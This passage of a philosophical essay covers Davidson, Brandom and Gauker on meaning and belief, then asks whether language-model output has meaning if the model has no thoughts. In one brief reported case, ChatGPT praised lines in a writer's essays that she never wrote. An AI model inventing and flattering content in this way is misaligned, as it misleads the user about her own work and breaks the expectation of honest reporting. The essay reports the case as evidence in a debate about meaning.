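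Speaker meaning requires a judgement about a single remark. Suppose a traveller passes through the village, says "The river is rising" and is never seen again. He may have been warning the villagers, or he may have been reciting a line from a ballad. They know what the words mean, but they have no other remarks or conduct of his to compare them with. They can say only that if they had asked him, he would have answered in one way or the other. Before Jones, they can use these conditionals but can't say what it was about the traveller that made one of them true. A lump of sugar that never goes near water is still soluble, and chemists can explain this by its structure. Jones explains the traveller's case in the same way, by supposing that he had a thought about the river and spoke to pass it on. For a different kind of speaker, the explanation might be something other than a thought.

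## The view that meaning and belief can only be attributed together

Someone listening to a speaker of an unknown language has to work out both what the speaker's words mean and what the speaker believes, without knowing either in advance. In *Thought and Talk* (1975), the American philosopher Donald Davidson took this to be the basic situation of anyone who understands a speaker. He held that speech and thought are each needed to understand the other, but that neither is enough to explain the other. He rejected the usual assumption that one of them is easier to understand and can therefore be used to explain the other. Chisholm had tried to explain language through thought, and Sellars had explained the concept of a thought through language.

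Davidson agreed with Chisholm that speaking requires thinking. A woman who says "The candle is out" as a sentence of English must intend to utter words that are true only if a certain candle is out, and must believe that she is doing so by making these sounds. She won't dwell on any of this, but without thoughts of this kind she would not be speaking. She need not believe that the candle is out, since she may be lying or joking. Unlike Chisholm, Davidson did not think such thoughts could explain what words mean, because a listener usually cannot discover thoughts this specific without understanding the words.

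### Radical interpretation

Davidson imagined an interpreter who begins with no knowledge of a speaker's language or particular beliefs. He called the interpreter's task radical interpretation and modelled it on a thought experiment by his mentor W. V. Quine, in which a linguist compiles a translation manual from scratch.

Suppose an English linguist who knows no German gets to know a German farmer called Kurt. She can often tell that Kurt holds a sentence true before she knows what it means, because he says it earnestly or nods when she repeats it. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, she can know that he takes a sentence to be true without knowing which truth he takes it to express. She then reasons as follows:

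1. Kurt holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, and it is raining near him at noon on Saturday.
2. Kurt and his neighbours generally hold "Es regnet" true when it is raining near them, and only then.
3. When one of them says "Es regnet", the sentence is true if and only if it is raining near the speaker at that time.

She observes the first of these and generalises to the second from many similar observations. The last belongs to a theory of what Kurt's sentences mean. She reached it by replacing "hold true" with "is true", which nothing she has observed justifies.

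Kurt's nod depends both on what the sentence means to him and on what he believes about the weather. Davidson called holding a sentence true a "vector of two forces", a phrase that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* quotes. Any of these combinations would make him nod on Saturday:

- "Es regnet" means that it is raining, and Kurt believes that it is raining.
- It means that it is snowing, and Kurt mistakes the rain for snow.
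- It means that the sun is shining, and Kurt believes, quite wrongly, that the sun is shining.
- It means that the saints are weeping, and Kurt believes that they weep whenever it rains.

The nod shows only that the meaning and the belief match. If the linguist knew one, she could work out the other, just as someone who knows the area of a rectangle can calculate its length from its width. But she knows neither, and simply watching Kurt for longer won't help. If he rejects the sentence whenever the sun comes out, she can still suppose that it means the sun is shining and that he is always wrong about the sun.

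### The principle of charity

Davidson's solution was to hold belief steady while working out meaning. The linguist assumes that Kurt is mostly right about what is in front of him and mostly consistent in what he accepts. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity, and they often call its two parts correspondence and coherence.

Correspondence requires her to assume that Kurt believes what she would believe in his position. If she were standing in a downpour in July, she would not believe that it was snowing or that the sun was out, so she rules out those interpretations. The weeping saints are harder to exclude because people hold unusual beliefs about what causes the weather, so she has to look at Kurt's other sentences. If he says "weint" of a crying child but never of the rain, and doesn't mention saints when it rains, she has no reason to include saints in her interpretation.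 She uses coherence to interpret words like "und". If Kurt often accepted a sentence of the form "A und B" while rejecting "A", she would conclude that "und" doesn't mean "and", not that he can't reason.

Charity doesn't require the linguist to agree with everything Kurt says. Suppose Kurt is indoors and says "Es regnet" because a neighbour's hose is spraying the window, while the linguist, in the garden, sees a clear sky. She keeps her interpretation of the sentence and attributes a false belief to him, because she would have made the same mistake in his place. Davidson thought errors about theoretical matters were generally easier to attribute than errors about what is obvious. For example, Kurt may be wrong about what causes thunder without casting doubt on what he means by "thunder".

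A statement can correctly say when a sentence is true without giving its meaning. "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green" is correct, since snow is white and grass is green, but the German sentence isn't about grass. Davidson replied that the interpreter needs a theory of the whole language, one that derives the truth conditions of every sentence from its words. An interpreter who connected "Schnee" with grass would go wrong when people pointed to a snowdrift and said "Das ist Schnee". Her statements also have to hold in situations that didn't arise, and the one about grass doesn't, because "Schnee ist weiss" would still have been true if grass had been brown.

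Davidson defended charity by arguing that what a belief is about depends on its place among many other beliefs, most of them true. He didn't regard charity as a guess about human intelligence that could prove wrong. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual schemes*, he concluded that "belief is in its nature veridical", so that large-scale error is impossible. His example was the ancients who supposedly believed that the earth was flat. We identify the earth partly as one of several large, cold bodies that circle a hot star. If some ancient people believed none of this, he asked, is it clear that their belief was about the earth?

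This example doesn't show as much as Davidson needed. An ancient farmer who stamped on the ground and said that it extended flat in every direction would be wrong about the ground under his feet, however little he knew about the sun. Davidson's argument is stronger in Kurt's case, because if Kurt were wrong about rain, clouds, wet clothes and puddles all at once, nothing would connect his belief with rain. A thinker may need some true beliefs about a thing, or at least some regular contact with it, but it doesn't follow that most of his beliefs about it must be true.

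Charity also leaves some choices open. In a light drizzle Kurt may reject "Es regnet". The linguist can explain this by supposing either that the sentence doesn't cover drizzle or that Kurt hasn't noticed any, and if she changes her view of his beliefs, she can adjust her view of his words to fit. She can ask him why his sleeve is damp, but she'll have to interpret his answer too. Davidson accepted that more than one complete theory would fit everything Kurt ever said and did. He compared such theories to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. He took what Kurt means to be the structure that all the successful theories share.

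### Whether thought requires language

Davidson's claims so far are about how a listener discovers what a speaker means and thinks. In *Thought and Talk* he also argued for the converse of "M entails T", namely that a creature cannot have thoughts unless it interprets the speech of others.

Davidson began with how precisely people describe thoughts. Suppose a dog seems to know that its master is home, and its master is Mr Smith, the president of a bank. Davidson saw no way to decide whether the dog also knows that Mr Smith is home, or that the president of the bank is home. The same difficulty can arise with people. A man who takes an apple rather than a pear may prefer apples, or red things, or whatever is on his left, and the quickest way to find out is to ask him. Davidson admitted that this doesn't prove that speechless creatures have no thoughts, only that their behaviour fits too many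 accounts of what they think.

His main argument has these steps:

1. A creature can have a belief only if it understands that it might be mistaken.
2. To understand this, it must grasp the difference between a true belief and a false one, so it must have the concept of belief.
3. It can acquire that concept only by interpreting speech, where people have to allow for differences between what a speaker holds true and what is true.
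4. So only a creature that interprets speech can have beliefs.

The hose illustrates the third step. The linguist needs the idea of a belief to explain how Kurt can accept "Es regnet" under a clear sky even though the sentence means what she thinks it does. Davidson extended the conclusion from beliefs to other thoughts because these depend on beliefs. For instance, nobody can wonder whether a gun is loaded without believing various things about guns.

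Animals give a reason to doubt the opening step. Davidson borrowed from Norman Malcolm the example of a dog that chases a squirrel and barks up the wrong tree. The dog seems to be mistaken, but it isn't clear why it must understand that it could be. A defender of Davidson might answer that otherwise nothing distinguishes a false belief from a response that misfires, as when a moth flies into a lamp. But if the squirrel chatters from another tree, the dog runs to that one. Unlike the moth, it has corrected its course in response to new evidence, and it could do so without any thought about its own beliefs.

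The difficulty is greater with young children. In a standard test of whether children understand false belief, a boy puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to another one. Most three-year-olds say the boy will look in the new cupboard, where the chocolate is, while most five-year-olds say he will look in the old one, where he thinks it is. If having the concept of belief requires passing this test, Davidson would have to say that a talkative three-year-old who fails it doesn't believe that the chocolate is in the cupboard. Some experimenters who tracked where infants look have suggested that infants already understand false beliefs, although others have had trouble repeating the results. If infants do understand them, they have the concept of belief before they can speak, and the third step is false.

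Davidson could avoid this by requiring less of a believer, perhaps only some sense that the world is independent of how it seems. But an animal without language might have that sense too, for example when it searches for food it can no longer see. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), considers several readings of "concept of belief" and argues from research on children and animals that at least one of Davidson's premises is false on each reading. The premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning between them, and then the conclusion doesn't follow. This is the best reply to Davidson because it doesn't depend on settling what any particular animal thinks.

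Roskies also doubts that Davidson's method gives speech a special status. An interpreter makes sense of Kurt by finding beliefs and desires that make his behaviour reasonable, and can do the same for much animal behaviour. Even if speech is the best evidence of belief, it need not be the only evidence. Similarly, a rash can help a doctor diagnose Lyme disease, although some patients have no rash and many rashes have other causes.

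A more general worry about Davidson's method is that he drew conclusions about what belief is from what an interpreter needs to attribute it. A dog, for example, might think something even if nobody could ever discover what it was. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* traces his claim that thought requires communication to this habit of asking about belief from the interpreter's position.

Hans-Johann Glock, in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, rejects Davidson's argument from the concept of belief but takes the problem about Mr Smith more seriously. He defends the view that animals can have simple thoughts, so the dog may believe that its master is home without believing anything that requires knowing about banks. In later work Davidson also argued that a creature that had always lived alone could not think, because two creatures have to react to the same object and to each other before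 anyone can say which object they are thinking about. Montminy, in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, replies that this shows at most that a thinker must be capable of such an exchange, not that it must already have taken part in one.

### Commitments and entitlements

Robert Brandom also connects meaning and belief, but in a different way from Davidson. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he developed Sellars's idea that an expression's meaning is its role in perception, inference and action into an account of what people do to one another when they talk. On this account, a speaker who makes an assertion takes on a commitment, and others may hold the speaker to what follows from it and ask for reasons. If they think the speaker is entitled to the commitment, they may also repeat the claim and refer anyone who challenges them back to the speaker.

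Brandom compared this to keeping score in a game. Suppose Kurt looks at his window and tells his wife Lena that it is raining. She asks how he knows, and he says there are drops on the glass. Lena opens the back door. "That's the neighbour's hose," she says. "The sky's clear." Kurt looks for himself and admits that he was wrong. This is how Lena's score for him changes:

| What happens | What Lena takes Kurt to be committed to | Whether she takes him to be entitled to it |
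|---|---|---|
| Kurt says that it is raining | It is raining, and so the street is getting wet | Yes, because he is at the window |
| He mentions the drops | The same, and there is water on the glass | Yes, because he has given a reason |
| Lena sees the hose and the clear sky | The same | Only to the water on the glass |
| Kurt admits his mistake | There is water on the glass | Yes |

Before Lena opened the door, she could have told her sister by phone that it was raining and relied on Kurt if her sister doubted it. After opening it, she no longer could. If Kurt had insisted that it was raining, he would have remained committed to the claim without being entitled to it. Kurt also keeps a score, and he counted himself as entitled until Lena spoke. Brandom didn't think there was an official scorekeeper whose version settles the matter.

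Brandom explained belief in terms of commitments, and someone who takes Kurt to have asserted that it is raining thereby attributes such a commitment to him. This preserves a normative link between meaning and belief, which concerns what Kurt has to answer for rather than what is going on inside him. If he had been lying, Lena would have been just as right to hold him to his claim, much as a man who promises to repay a loan owes the money even if he never meant to repay it. People also have commitments they have never considered. If Kurt says that Emil is his sister's son, he is committed to Emil's being his nephew, whether or not this has occurred to him. Brandom therefore distinguished the commitments people would acknowledge from the rest, and "believes" can refer to either.

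The score does not include the inner episodes that Chisholm and Sellars argued about. Kurt's assertion entails that he has undertaken a commitment, but not that any such episode caused him to speak. On Brandom's account, though, Lena still has to treat Kurt as committed, which looks like a thought about him. Brandom answered that people can do this in practice, by relying on a speaker and rebuking him when he lets them down. But Lena's rebuke has to be for *saying something false* rather than for, say, talking too loudly, and it is hard to see what makes it so unless she has some grasp of what Kurt said.

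### Gauker's criticism and his alternative

One might expect a theory of meaning to explain how people use words to help each other get things done. In *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching*, Gauker (2025) complains that Sellars neglected this basic communication, and he extends the complaint to Davidson. He studied with both and thinks that trying to analyse meaning distracted them from it.

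A tourist in Salzburg asks a passer-by the way to St Peter's church, and the passer-by tells him to go to the end of the street and turn left. According to Gauker, neither needs to think about what the words mean or what the other intends. Davidson held that an interpreter needs something equivalent to a theory of the speaker's meaning, and when critics called this absurd, he answered that the process need not be conscious. He also denied that people have such a theory written out in their brains, so his supporters can say that the theory describes what the tourist can do, not how he does it. This makes the view less absurd, but they then have to accept Gauker's point that the theory doesn't explain how the tourist understands the directions.

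Gauker raises two further objections to Davidson. The first is that Davidson, who thought communication didn't require a shared language, ignores how much the meaning of one person's words depends on what others in the community mean by them. Gauker compares his picture to a ship on which every pirate speaks his own language and interprets all the others. The second is that Davidson's method matches a foreigner's sentences with sentences the interpreter already understands. The interpreter learns that Kurt's sentence is true when it is raining, but this doesn't explain what she understands by "It is raining". To explain that, Davidson would have to appeal to her beliefs and to the way other people make sense of her, and Gauker finds this account very thin.

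Gauker argues against Sellars that rules for using words could all be in force without helping speakers cooperate. Imagine a language whose speakers reliably call dogs "dogs" and pigs "pigs", but whose rules permit only one conclusion from either remark, "How very nice!" The speakers could not use the distinction between dogs and pigs for anything further. Rules for conversation are also hard to find. If a man tells his companion that there is firewood stacked next to the white boulder, no rule determines what she must do, because she first has to consider whether she wants a fire. Sellars's defenders can answer that the imagined language would lack most of the inferences that give "dog" its meaning for us. But they would still have to explain why our inferences are better.

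In Gauker's alternative, basic communication depends on mental images, which need not be conscious. A man who takes a tap apart can see in his imagination how the pieces will fit together before he tries them. Such images can also lead people to speak, and what they say limits the images their hearers form. The hearer's images need not resemble the speaker's, as long as they could have led the hearer to say the same thing. Statements about meaning come later, when people need to regulate a practice that already works. If someone doesn't know the word "dissembling", a friend can explain that it means hiding one's feelings without quite lying. Gauker regards this as a proposal about how to use the word, which precedent supports but doesn't dictate.

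Gauker holds that a meaning statement doesn't report a thought in the speaker, and that a proposal about how to use a word doesn't entail that the speaker has one. Speech still depends on thinking, since he counts handling images as thinking, but it need not be thinking *that* something is so. This account works best for taps, dogs and directions. It is less clear how images could account for "It isn't raining", because a picture of a dry street fits many other remarks, or for "The harvest was better last year", because a picture of a full barn doesn't show which year it belongs to.

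### What follows from a meaning statement

On Davidson's view, we can't infer from the meaning of a sentence alone that the speaker believes it. He pointed out that once people understand a sentence, they can use it for almost any purpose, so a man can say "Snow is white" in a mocking tone to show that he doesn't believe it. But if Kurt holds "Es regnet" true and means by it that it is raining, then he believes that it is raining. This is a conceptual entailment, but one of its premises, that Kurt holds the sentence true, is already about his mind.

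Davidson also supports a broader entailment, that anyone who means things by his words has many beliefs. He reached it by reflecting on what interpretation requires, rather than by empirical discovery, as with the composition of water. It doesn't rest on a definition either. In *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, Davidson denied that anyone could analyse belief, desire or meaning in terms of the other two. Force and mass offer a rough comparison. A trolley's acceleration depends on both the force applied to it and its mass, and physicists use the two concepts together without defining either in terms of the other.

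Davidson was willing to call the everyday way of explaining people's words and actions a theory, so in that sense his entailment is relative to a theory. Sellars's is relative to a theory in a different way, because his villagers can say what remarks mean before Jones gives them his theory, and could still do so if they gave it up. For Davidson, statements about what speakers mean and what they believe belong to the same theory, and nobody can keep those about meaning and discard those about belief. A linguist who interpreted a language model's replies as she interprets Kurt's would be attributing beliefs to it from the first sentence, but the entailment doesn't establish which things the theory is true of.

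## Whether words can have meaning when the system that produces them has no thoughts

A person who reads a language model's replies as ordinary English, but doubts that the model believes anything, accepts a meaning statement and rejects a mental-state statement. Whether she can do so consistently depends on which of these three claims she gives up:

1. A language model's words mean what they seem to mean.
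2. Words have meaning only if whatever produces them has thoughts.
3. The model has no thoughts.

Three claims can't all be true: a model's words have meaning, only a thinker can produce words with meaning, and the model doesn't think. Suppose a model prints "Madrid is the capital of Spain", and assume that only a thinker can produce words with meaning. If the sentence has its usual meaning, then the model thinks. If the model doesn't think, then the sentence is meaningless, although the same words in an atlas would be true.

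In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) set out a version of this puzzle whose second and third claims are about communicative intentions, which Grice described as intentions to affect an audience. Their version is narrower, since a system could have thoughts about Madrid without intending to affect anybody's beliefs. They point out that critics of chatbots rely on the first claim. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays, and it praised lines in them that she had never written. She could call this false only because the output meant that her essays contained those lines. In support of the third claim, they observe that developers train chatbots to produce text that human raters would prefer, and that this training is not guaranteed to consistently favour text conveying any particular information.

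Stone and Stojnić reject the second claim. Emily Bender and three colleagues, who nicknamed language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, reject the first. They argued that when one side of a conversation doesn't mean anything, the other side's impression of understanding it is an illusion. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever reject the third and argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with humans.

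### Whose thoughts meaning requires

The second claim is about the producer of the words, whereas Chisholm's question to Sellars was about the people whose language it is. His principle that thought is the source of intentionality doesn't specify whose thought. A model that prints an English sentence is using the language of English speakers, who have thoughts. If meaning requires only that the speakers of the language have thoughts, the model's words can have meaning even if the model has no thoughts.

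David Lewis worked out a view of this kind in 1975. As Cappelen and Dever summarise it, natural languages rest on conventions of truthfulness and trust. English speakers try to say "It is raining" only when it is raining, and their listeners come to believe that it is. They do this partly because they expect each other to, much as drivers keep to one side of the road because they expect others to. On this account, a statement about what an English sentence means entails that English speakers have certain beliefs and expectations. As with Grice's account of sentence meaning, it entails nothing about whatever produced a particular copy of the sentence.

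A system's outputs can also fall under a convention that the system doesn't take part in. Stone and Stojnić compare a chatbot to a chess program. The program's outputs count as chess moves because its designers made it act in accordance with the rules, even though it doesn't intentionally follow them.

Lewis's account explains what "It is raining" means in English, but not which marks and noises count as that sentence. Hilary Putnam's *Brains in a vat* (1981) begins with an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Most people would deny that the ant has drawn Churchill. Similarly, if the wind scratches "Hund" into a German beach, the marks may only look like the German word, even if there are German speakers nearby.

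The ant doesn't intend to depict Churchill, but it has also never seen him or a picture of him. Putnam concluded that a term refers to an object only if the two have an appropriate causal connection, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* puts it. But the ant lacks both the intention and the connection, so the case can't show which of them matters.

Suppose a parrot has picked up "It is raining" from its English-speaking owner and repeats the words on a sunny day. The parrot does not intend to describe the weather. Sellars would deny that it has said anything, because the sounds play no part in what it infers or does. Yet most people would agree that it has reproduced an English sentence and that the sentence is false that day. If they are right, a suitable history can give sounds the meaning of a sentence even when whatever produces them has no matching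 thought.

Human speakers also sometimes produce sentences without the matching thought. In an example from Stone and Stojnić, a trivia contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but by a slip of the tongue she says "rats" instead of "cats". She loses the point because "rats" still means rats, which makes her sentence false. She has no thought that rats belong to the cat family. So when M is about sentence meaning, M can be true and T false even of an ordinary person. A Gricean can accept this, since she *meant* that cats belong to the family, and she did have that thought. But the contestant is still a thinker, so her case doesn't show whether a sentence can have meaning when its producer has no thoughts at all.

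### Derived intentionality

Philosophers have usually explained the meaning of machines' output by appealing to the people who built the machines. For example, a bank's computer inserts a customer's name and balance into a letter, or a sign at a railway station shows that a train is late. In a passage that Stone and Stojnić quote, Searle says we naturally describe tools as if they had purposes of their own because they are "extensions of our purposes". The sign's intentionality is derived, because the sign is about the train only by virtue of what people use it to do.

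The designers don't need to have had each message in mind. A bank's letter can use "you" to refer to a customer the designers have never met, because they intended the word to refer to whoever received the letter. Engineers have built programs that turn weather simulation results into written forecasts. If such a program prints "Gales in the north by evening", it may be a forecast that nobody had considered before, but engineers decided which figures would lead to the word "gales".

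This explanation fits language models badly, as Stone and Stojnić argue. The models generally don't start with data to put into words, and no engineer has decided which words should express which facts. Training automatically adjusts an enormous number of numerical settings, and even the engineers find the results hard to analyse. When ChatGPT printed "those pieces" in its conversation with Guinzburg, the phrase apparently referred to her essays, but no designer had arranged that. If the meaning of such output derives from people's thoughts, the most promising candidates are the thoughts of the many people who wrote the training text.

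### The octopus and the history of words

One objection to this proposal is that a system can learn from text only how words are arranged. Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on form (words without the things they are about) has no way to learn meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable through which two English speakers exchange messages. It knows no English, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict one person's replies to the other with great accuracy. Yet it has never observed the things they write about. It might learn that "rope" often occurs near "boat" and "knot", but it couldn't pick out the rope if shown a rope and a bucket.

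Bender and Koller's argument dates from a time when the best-known language models learned from text alone. Many now also process images, and developers use people's ratings of the output in further training. The argument also concerns what a system can learn, rather than whether its output has meaning. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe the claim that models can't produce meaningful text as only a "natural inference" from Bender and Koller's discussion. An octopus that understood nothing might still send messages in English, as the parrot does.

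Even as an argument about competence, the story seems to require too much of speakers. Putnam pointed out that speakers rely on experts, so someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use "beech" to refer to beeches.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use the work of Putnam and Kripke to answer the objection that models have access only to form. They compare two ways the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. In one, ants at a picnic happen to crawl into that pattern. In the other, a logic student called Luke sends the words in a text message. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, and it contained the same mistake, since Kurt Gödel proved the result. Luke's only substantial belief about Peano therefore fits Gödel instead. Yet his message is a false statement about Peano, not a true one about Gödel.

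Luke's word refers to Peano because of its history, which runs from the sentence he read back through earlier speakers and writers to Peano himself. A model's training text has the same kind of history. If a model trained on the sentence Luke read then prints "Peano", its word may refer to Peano for the same reason, even though no one could tell from the letters alone whose name it is.

Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the right speech community, which for "Peano" is one whose use of the name goes back to Peano. They take models' ordinary conversation as initial evidence that models do belong, but they leave the question open. Stone and Stojnić make this view sound more definite when they describe Mandelkern and Linzen as arguing that ChatGPT should be regarded as a member of our linguistic community.

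Membership might in turn require a modest intention to use a word as others in the community do. Children seem to have this intention without being able to describe it. Mandelkern and Linzen don't decide whether a model could have it. If the intention is necessary, a model needs at least one kind of mental state before its words can refer, and a version of the second claim still holds.

Luke has plenty of thoughts, including a false one about Peano, so his case shows how little a thinker needs to know to refer to something. It doesn't show that a system without thoughts could refer to anything. The same is true of another of their examples, Izzy, a man kept in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves, and he eventually learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would say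 that Izzy's words refer to things outside, so isolation doesn't prevent reference. But they would also say that he wants to get out, and therefore that he has thoughts.

### Libraries and new sentences

Photocopiers provide a better test, because nobody believes they think. Lederman and Mahowald imagine that a page falls out of a biography of Shakespeare and flies into a malfunctioning photocopier, which copies it by accident. The name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because it was copied from the name the biographer wrote. They call the biographer's meaning basic and the copy's derivative. This supports the conclusion suggested by the parrot example, since the copy has meaning even though the photocopier has no thoughts and nobody intended to make the copy.

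They use this distinction to develop the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. On this view, which they call bibliotechnism, models transmit what people have written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. The difficulty is that models often produce sentences nobody has written before. Those sentences aren't copies, so their meaning must come from somewhere else.

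Copying individual words isn't enough to produce a meaningful sentence. A program that repeatedly picks single words at random from a library might happen to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald judge that each word has its meaning but that the row of words isn't a sentence, because nothing about its origin joins the words together. They contrast this with a program that replaces the names in existing sentences with other names, which might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, and perhaps nobody had ever thought of it, but it has meaning because the program reliably takes the structure of its sentences from ones that people wrote.

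Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a program's output inherits its meaning when the program reliably preserves the intelligibility of the text it learned from. Preserving grammar isn't enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. As evidence that language models preserve intelligibility, they note that models nearly always produce intelligible text and would very probably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

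This is a plausible account of how a new sentence could have meaning without a thinker to produce it, but it doesn't explain how a model can produce new intelligible sentences on almost any subject. A photocopier produces intelligible text by copying the shapes on a page, and the program that swaps names does so by leaving everything else in place, but a language model does neither. If the best explanation of its success turned out to involve something like beliefs, its sentences would still have derivative meaning, but we would have reason to doubt the claim that it has no thoughts.

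Stone and Stojnić reach a similar conclusion about new sentences by asking what makes a mark an instance of one word rather than another. The "racket" that people play tennis with and the "racket" that keeps them awake are different words with separate histories. Stone and Stojnić hold that the word used depends on which item the speaker's mental dictionary supplied and on where that item came from. The philosopher David Kaplan holds instead that the speaker's intention determines the word, but slips of the tongue count against this. A man who intends to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat", and he has then used the word "bat".

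Similarly, a language model represents each occurrence of a word as a long list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. Training pushes the numbers for "racket" in one direction when words such as "tennis" and "serve" are nearby, and in another when words such as "din" and "banging" are. The model then uses these numbers to produce text, so its "racket", unlike a mark left by the wind, is connected with one of the two English words.

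Stone and Stojnić call meaning of this kind a low bar. They think even a simple program that retrieves passages and stitches them together with paraphrases would clear it, although everyone agrees that such a program has no mind. The fact that a system's sentences have meaning in this sense is therefore very little evidence that it thinks.

### Names that a model introduces

A word with no history of human use is harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for that person and use it to state true facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, became involved in the committee that oversaw the Terror and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably nobody had ever called him that, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text.

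Lederman and Mahowald consider whether other people's intentions could give a model's words their reference. Human raters influence many models during training, but they expect that models without this training could do the task well enough. The makers of a thermometer intend its display to show temperatures, including ones nobody has thought of, and the makers of a model might have a similarly general intention. But if one team built a model to measure the probability of sentences and another built the same model as a chatbot, it would be odd if only the chatbot produced meaningful text. Lederman and Mahowald think readers are a more promising source of reference. Yet a reader can interpret marks made by the wind just as easily as a person's sentence, so this proposal has to explain why only the sentence has meaning.

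The remaining candidate is the user who asked for the name. Against this, they judge that "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre even if a random process had happened to produce the same request. This judgment is weak evidence, because few people have firm opinions about such a peculiar case. Their own account also implies that the random request would be only a row of words, not a sentence.

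Lederman and Mahowald offer a simpler explanation, that the model *intends* the name to stand for Robespierre. They combine it with interpretationism, which they associate with Davidson and Daniel Dennett. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Anyone who gives the view some credence should then become more confident that models have such states. This argument moves from meaning to thought, but it depends on a theory of what thoughts are, and it supports only an increase in confidence. Stone and Stojnić report Lederman and Mahowald as concluding that the name can refer to Robespierre only if GPT-4 intended it to, which is a stronger claim than the one they argue for.

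In reply, Stone and Stojnić imagine a friend who plays the same game and produces nearly the same description. The friend is thinking of Paul Barras, another figure of the French Revolution, but has misremembered the facts. They say his text is still about Robespierre. This is open to doubt, because Luke's message shows that a name can refer to one person even when the accompanying description fits someone else. By the same reasoning, the friend may have said false things about Barras.

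Their verdict is more convincing if "Marion Starlight" works like "Jack the Ripper", which refers to whoever committed certain murders in London in 1888, even though the people who use the name don't know who that was. A name of this kind needs only a description that fits one person, and GPT-4 composed its description from words that already had meanings, so the new name would not require an intention directed at Robespierre. Something still has to link the name to the description, and in the actual experiment the user's request could do this.

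### From what models do to what they think

Cappelen and Dever start from what people observe when they use a chatbot. If someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers correctly. They then argue that whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that whatever knows things believes them. They also argue that answering is an action, that actions have intentions behind them, and that intentions involve goals. They conclude that ChatGPT has a whole mind.

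They call these connections reasonable transitions and take no position on whether the connections hold by the nature of the states involved. For instance, an action is strong evidence of an intention, even if somebody could discover an exception. Their argument therefore doesn't need M to entail T. It also doesn't start from M, because its starting point, "ChatGPT understands the question", is already a statement about a mind. Stone and Stojnić can agree that "Paris is the capital of France" has its usual meaning when ChatGPT prints it and still reject that starting point. The philosopher Emma Borg, whom Cappelen and Dever quote, also accepts that such output has meaning, but she denies that it consists of assertions because it meets a standard of plausibility, not truth. Cappelen and Dever answer that people also make things up and reason badly, and nobody concludes that people don't make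 assertions.

Cappelen and Dever cite the judgements of hundreds of millions of users in billions of conversations as evidence for their starting point, and they think these outweigh a few philosophers' reactions to a story about an octopus. But the number of judgements matters less if all the users are responding to the same feature of the output. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing users' statements as questions, and he reported that users felt they were talking to a sympathetic listener. A million more such users wouldn't have made that impression more reliable. ELIZA's history shows that feeling understood is poor evidence on its own. It doesn't show that users of current models are mistaken, because those models do far more than ELIZA did.

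### Arguing in either direction

Suppose everyone agreed that if a model's words have meaning, the model has thoughts. One person could then conclude that the model has thoughts because its words have meaning, while another could conclude that its words are meaningless because it has no thoughts. Both arguments rely on the same entailment, so it can't show which conclusion is right.

Cappelen and Dever illustrate this with a murder by shooting. If Smith killed Jones, Smith must have a gun. A detective with a signed confession can infer that Smith has a gun, even if most people in the area don't. But if the only evidence against Smith is that he owed Jones money, and a careful search of his house and the gun shop's records finds nothing, the detective should begin to doubt that Smith did it. Which inference the detective should draw depends on whether there is better independent evidence about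 the killing or about the gun.

Someone who argues from meaning to thought has to show that the words have the kind of meaning that requires thought in their producer. The English words on the screen have sentence meaning, but so do the words on the photocopier's page. Speaker meaning does require thought, at least on Grice's account, but then the person has to show that the model means something by the words. The two kinds of meaning are easy to confuse. For example, someone might argue that the model's sentence means that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that whoever means that must have Madrid in mind, and that the model therefore has Madrid in mind. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise is about a sentence and the second is about a speaker.

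Anyone who argues that a model's words have no meaning because the model has no thoughts needs independent evidence that it doesn't think. The fact that it predicts text isn't enough. Cappelen and Dever object that this doesn't show that the model *only* predicts text, just as Michael Jordan's being a basketball player doesn't show that he is only a basketball player. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) also criticizes arguments that try to debunk the idea that models have minds. Disputes about the evidence are hard to settle, partly because they stem from deep disagreements about what language and cognition are, as Millière and Buckner observe in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026).

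Even if we had good evidence that a model has no thoughts, to conclude that its sentences are meaningless we would also have to assume that a sentence's meaning depends on the thoughts of whatever produces each copy. Slips of the tongue and accidental photocopies count against that assumption. Bender and her colleagues can reply that readers merely interpret the model's output as if it had meaning. But then they have to say the same of the accidental photocopy, or explain why the photocopy's history gives it meaning when the history of a model's sentence doesn't.

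## What a system's outputs can show about whether it understands

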